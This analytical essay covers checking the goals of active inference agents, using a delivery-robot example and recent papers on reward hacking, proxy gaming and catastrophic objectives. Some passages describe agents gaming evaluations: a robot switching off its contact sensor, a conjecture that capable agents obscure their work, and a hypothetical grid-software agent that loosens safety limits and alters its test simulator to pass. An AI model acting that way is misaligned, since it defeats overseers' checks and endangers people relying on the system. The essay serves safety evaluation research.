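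Few people can say whether a preferred probability of 0.00004 for a bump is too high, but the inspector can take logarithms to convert it to ten minutes' delay per bump. The inspector then asks the designer whether a parcel should arrive ten minutes late to prevent one bump, then twenty, then thirty. The designer doesn't have to give an exact figure, because at λ = 1 the robot takes the slow route at any weight above 25.2, so it is enough to know that the designer would accept a thirty-minute delay.

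The objective also determines how much time the robot will spend to gain information. At λ = 1, if its model included a coin, the robot would spend up to 42 seconds finding out how the coin had landed, and many designers would object to that.

The inspector has to ask about several pairs of outcomes, because the trade-off rates can vary. In the driving model by Engström and colleagues, the penalty for slowing to 1 m/s below the limit is 0.5 nats, but slowing from 4 to 5 m/s below it adds another 4.5. For a robot that learned its preferences by counting its own trips, the penalty for a bump was 2.04 nats on the fast route and 2.40 on the slow one.

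Reading the exchange rates is a quick way to find a wrong weight. It can't reveal a false prediction or a sensor that misses bumps, and it can't reveal something the designer left out, because that has no exchange rate.

### Looking for outcomes with no stated preference

To find omissions, the inspector lists every variable in the world model and writes the preference beside it, leaving a blank where there is none. Some entries will be blank. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from pymdp, a software library for active inference. In the example, a simulated animal looks for cheese in one of the two arms of a T-maze. The animal observes its position, its reward and a cue to where the cheese is. These observations can combine in 24 ways, but the animal has preferences only about the reward.

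A blank entry may be harmless, or it may cause the same problem as in the vase example, where equal preferences for "intact" and "broken" gave the robot a reason to break the vase. Wilson and colleagues suggest, for other reasons, that agents could count information gain only for observations they have preferences about. The robot would then have no reason to break the vase, because its only reason was that doing so made the vase's fate less predictable. Taken literally, though, the suggestion would also remove the value of visiting the cue in the T-maze, because the agent has no preference about what the cue shows.

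The inspector should also enter outcomes that nobody expected, such as the 0-minute trip that leaves the parcel at the start. If the preferences come from the cost formula, that trip will have a high probability, which makes the fault obvious.

The list covers only what the model contains. If the robot's model has no variable for the force of a bump, the inspector has to notice the omission by watching people and robots in a real corridor.

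### Comparing the robot's ranking of plans with the designer's

Next, the designer ranks some plans before seeing how the robot scores them. For the office, the designer puts the slow route first, but the robot gives the fast route the better score. This comparison also reveals faults that are hard to see in the exchange rates. For example, a weight of 23 is too low only because the robot also values information.

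The choice of test buildings affects whether the inspector finds the fault. Leaving information aside, a robot with weight $w$ switches to the slow route when the fast route's chance of a bump exceeds $2/w + 0.01$. That is 21% for a weight of 10 and 7.7% for a weight of 30. The two robots choose differently only in buildings where the chance is between these figures, so tests at 5% and 40% would not reveal the fault. If the inspector picked ten buildings at random with chances between 0 and 50%, all ten tests would miss the fault about 4.5% of the time. If the faulty weight were 24 instead of 10, they would miss it about 71% of the time, though it would also do less harm because it leads to the wrong route in fewer buildings.

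If the designer judges plans by watching simulated trips, the simulation needs bump rates from an independent record, such as a ceiling camera, rather than from the robot's own predictions. If it used the robot's false 2% estimate, the fast route would perform better in the simulation and the designer would approve it.

People can only rank plans that someone has thought of, and the designer would probably not think to list "turn the side without sensors toward people".

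### Changing one part at a time

Once the inspector knows that the robot prefers the wrong route, the cause is still unclear. The inspector can replace the robot's estimate of the bump rate with the measured one, put the estimate back, and then replace the weight with the designer's. The results for four faulty robots differ:

| Fault | Correct bump rate only | Correct weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
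| Weight of 10 | fast | slow | slow |
| Bump rate of 2% | slow | fast | slow |
| Both of these | fast | fast | slow |
| Planning bends predictions toward the goal | fast | fast | fast |

The inspector can't tell from behaviour alone whether the goal or the prediction is wrong, but here can compare the prediction with a record of real trips. If correcting both the goal and the prediction changes nothing, the inspector should check the free-energy formula or the planner.

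The test needs correct values as inputs, so it is only as reliable as the designer's answers and the records. It doesn't work for the 2012 design by Friston and colleagues, which puts both the goal and the predictions in one set of transition beliefs.

### Offering a sensor shortcut

Finally, the inspector gives the robot a switch that turns off its contact sensor. The inspector also moves the switch farther away and records how much delay the robot will accept to reach it, which is more informative than recording only whether the robot uses it. If the robot's preferences are over sensor readings, it would accept a delay of almost 2 minutes at a weight of 23, and a longer one at the correct weight of 30.

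A robot can pass a check by a narrow margin. For example, the robot with preferences over hidden states kept its sensor on by a margin of only 0.18 nats, and it would turn the sensor off if doing so saved 11 seconds.

The robot may also pass because its model doesn't include the switch. Before counting a pass, the inspector should let the robot learn what the switch does or add the effect to the robot's model. Even then, the result applies only to this shortcut. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) distinguishes direct interference with a reward mechanism from changes to how an agent processes rewards. For the delivery robot, this suggests two tests, one involving tape over the sensor and one involving access to the software that decides which contacts count as bumps.

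### Whether separate beliefs and preferences make checking easier

Wilson and colleagues argue that an active inference agent's behavior is unusually easy to explain. An observer can inspect the agent's beliefs and its preferences, which act as desires, and work out why it acted as it did. This is much harder with a deep network trained to map images directly to actions.

This is true of the delivery robot, since the inspector could correct one number without changing the rest. But the inspector could run the same test on a reinforcement-learning robot with a hand-written reward and a separate model of the corridor. The advantage comes from keeping goals separate from predictions, which neither active inference nor reinforcement learning guarantees.

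They also claim that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions and not its decision mechanism, because the mechanism always optimises expected free energy. This claim is too strong, because the image-moving agent in the last row of the table, which almost always chose "down", also failed because of its formula.

Their experiment doesn't test the argument, because they didn't try to diagnose a faulty agent from its model. They used a simplified T-maze in which one arm has cheese and the other has a shock, with either arrangement equally likely. A cue reveals where the cheese is, and the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and measured its empowerment, which is the most information its choice of action could carry about its next observation. Empowerment was 1 bit at the start,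 0 in an arm and 1.585 bits after the agent had seen the cue. Their version of empowerment also ignores preferences, so an agent that preferred the shock would get the same three values as one that preferred the cheese.

### When a neural network holds the model

A stated preference is easy to interpret only if the inspector knows what its variable stands for. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) built a game like Pong in which the agent moves a bat to catch a falling ball. The agent's only preference is a bell curve over a collision signal, centred on 1. Under the game's formula, however, a perfect catch gives a signal of only about 0.44. The agent can still play well because a better catch always brings the signal closer to 1, but an inspector who hadn't seen the formula could wrongly assume that 1 means a perfect catch.

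In one version, the agent receives an image, and a small neural network converts it into four numbers, including the collision signal. Kaul and colleagues trained the network on 30,000 images with at most light noise. On clean images of 32 by 32 pixels, the agent caught the ball in 90% of the easiest trials and 67% of the hardest. With random specks at ten times the highest rate used in training, these success rates fell to 39% and 12%. The stated preference hadn't changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the network's collision signal had become unreliable.

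A network can also encode the preferences themselves, as in the agents that Shin, Nguyen and their colleagues trained on demonstrations. An inspector can't read these preferences from a table, but can change one feature of an outcome at a time and record how the outcome's log-probability changes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, recommend this kind of perturbation for opaque reward models. It measures how much of one feature offsets a change in another near the examples tested, but the network may behave quite differently elsewhere.

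Some agents don't keep a separate world model. In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) define the desired distribution as proportional to the exponential of total reward. They train a network to predict a distribution of total rewards directly from a state and an action, without learning how states follow one another. If the delivery robot worked this way, its estimate of the bump rate would be mixed with its weight on bumps throughout the network, so the inspector couldn't correct either one alone without retraining.

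Some designs fall in between. *AXIOM* (2025) divides game images into objects and learns how they move and interact, so an inspector may be able to recognise some of what it has learned. Dutta and colleagues put an explicit layer around a language model, with separate parts for what the agent believes, what it could learn by asking a question, and which final outcomes matter. An inspector could read that layer even though the language model remains opaque.

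Comparing plans and offering shortcuts only require observing the agent's choices, so both checks still work for large networks. They work equally well for agents trained on rewards. As active inference models become harder to read, the approach therefore loses most of its advantage for checking goals.

### Theory that applies whatever the objective is called

Wang and Huang prove a result about any agent whose evaluation leaves something out. They assume that the quality of its work has $N$ aspects, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. More effort on an aspect improves it, with diminishing returns. If $w_i$ is the true importance of aspect $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the importance were

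$$\tilde w_i = \delta r_i + (1-\delta)\,w_i \ \text{ if evaluated}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\delta)\,w_i \ \text{ if not}$$

Here $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest comes from the designer's real aims, which the agent has partly absorbed. They prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than the designer would want, and typically puts in less.

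Suppose the delivery robot divides its effort between avoiding bumps, which its evaluation covers, and keeping any contact gentle, which it doesn't. The two are equally important, quality grows with the square root of effort, the evaluation gives bumps their true importance, and $\delta$ is 0.8. An even split would be best, but the robot puts 96% of its effort into avoiding bumps and 4% into gentleness, which lowers total quality by about 17%. An ordinary active inference planner has no preferences beyond the stated ones, so its $\delta$ is effectively 1, and it would make no separate effort to be gentle.

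Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$, to predict where an agent will put too much or too little effort. They say that an evaluated aspect gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The example contradicts this. Avoiding bumps has an index of exactly 1 but receives almost twice the right amount of effort, because effort taken from gentleness goes to it instead. The index is still useful for comparing aspects that matter equally, and they build a seven-step assessment around it that resembles the first two checks above.

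They also prove that coverage falls as agents gain tools, assuming that each tool adds an aspect to evaluate and a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another. If half the pairs do, 10 tools give about 33 aspects and 100 tools give 2,575. An evaluation that covers three aspects per tool would then cover about 92% of the aspects with 10 tools and 12% with 100. These percentages count all aspects equally, so low coverage needn't mean a large loss. They conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will also put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

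Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer has to communicate to make a very capable agent safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them, as prior preferences over outcomes do. Their theorem assumes an agent that only maximises the stated reward, so it applies most directly to active inference when λ is large enough to outweigh information and entropy.

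They assume that the designer fixes the stated reward $\hat r$ in advance and that the agent then learns exactly how its environment works. They also assume that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can reach. If performance is to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big]$$

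The left side is the number of bits of information that the stated reward contains about the true reward $r^*$. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$ of "yes". $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of true performance when the agent optimises a reward that somebody chose without knowing what the designer wants. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

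If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is 2.33 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the designer has to communicate at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is 0.99, the delivery robot's chance of a clean trip by the slow route, 2.4 bits might be enough. The bound is therefore large only if every individual outcome is hard to reach.

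Much depends on what counts as one outcome. An exact recording of every sensor during a trip is almost impossible to reproduce, but a designer can treat all clean 3-minute trips as equally good. A second theorem allows such groups and uses the chance of reaching the most reachable one. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much, because in a deterministic world outcomes in the same group should be about equally reachable. That doesn't hold for the delivery robot, because any given recording is possible in only a few buildings, while nearly all buildings allow some clean trip. Their argument is more plausible for an agent that could rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody has imagined.

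In one example, a coding agent manages software for a power grid. Its stated goals are few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that could do this would also mislead an inspector who compared plans in a simulator the agent could alter.

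A third theorem is more encouraging. It applies to agents that stay close to harmless default behaviour and choose plan $\pi$ with probability proportional to $P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda\hat R(\pi)}$, where $P_0$ is the default and $\hat R$ is the expected stated reward. Even if the designer can communicate very little, some stated reward and some positive λ give better results than the default, as long as the default behaviours aren't all equally good. An active inference agent that chooses plans with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$ follows a similar rule, which gives some support to the idea that moderate preferences are safer. But the theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, and the delivery robot's random choices made it less reliable when its weight was correct.

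The theorems also don't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want while it works, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce the risk.

### Whose uncertainty to use

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that researchers often judge an agent using a probability distribution that they also treat as the agent's own prior. The prior is part of the agent's design, so it should be tested too. Marklund et al. instead measure performance against the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about the designer's own goals, because people who could eventually write down their preferences may not know beforehand what they would write.

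So a low expected free energy is not evidence that an active inference agent performs well. The robot with the false 2% estimate gives its own plan a good score, but an inspector using the measured bump rate would not.

The paper also separates disappointing results from harmful ones by comparing them with a baseline, the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose a person would otherwise carry the parcels, at the equivalent of 5 minutes per trip. The misspecified robot, at 4.0, would then be an improvement, although a correctly specified one would achieve 3.3. If the person's figure were 3.5, the misspecified robot would make things worse.

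To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues add an orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the game *Minecraft*, this might be a world of random blocks where a city used to be. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \;\le\; \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value, $V^{\varnothing}$ is the baseline, and $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. In one of their grid worlds the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved or would have achieved.

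In an early version of their March paper, they used the performance of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal as the reference value. They now reject it because it depends on what such an agent would happen to do. $\bar V$ in the theorem above is a quantity of this kind, so although the inequality still follows from its assumptions, it is less clear that falling below its threshold would be a catastrophe.

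### What researchers have tested so far

By late 2026, researchers had tested active inference agents on tasks well beyond small grids, but far from the open-ended work that language-model agents do. Kaul and colleagues report that most agents run in small environments with discrete states, and that earlier versions of Pong for active inference used grids of 5 by 6 or 8 by 4 cells. They ran more than 10,000 simulations of their own continuous game. The versions that worked from images took three days on four graphics processors. They compared the agents with a simple formula for where the ball would land, not with reinforcement learning.

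*AXIOM* covers ten simple games, with 10,000 interactions each, and *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) extends the approach to a robot arm. Dutta and colleagues used a guessing game with seven large language models and 25 to 300 candidates.

Akgül and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of the approach with reinforcement learning, using 19 simulated control tasks, five of which required agents to work from images. On seven tasks with soft-bodied robots, their agent ranked 1.5 on average for learning speed, compared with 2.0 for the next best method. They write that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. They scored every agent on the reward it was trained to collect, so an agent that hacked the reward would still have scored well.

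No published study appears to directly compare reward hacking in active inference agents and in agents trained on rewards, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. Related work covers either reinforcement learning, as in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), or language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to a set of small safety tests from 2017.

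Akgül and colleagues have already built much of what a comparison would need, including a baseline that copies their own agent with only the active inference component removed. Researchers could train both agents on faulty rewards like those of Pan and colleagues, then score them on a true reward that neither agent receives. They would have to repeat this at several preference strengths, because a weak preference could make an agent look safe when it is just worse at its task.
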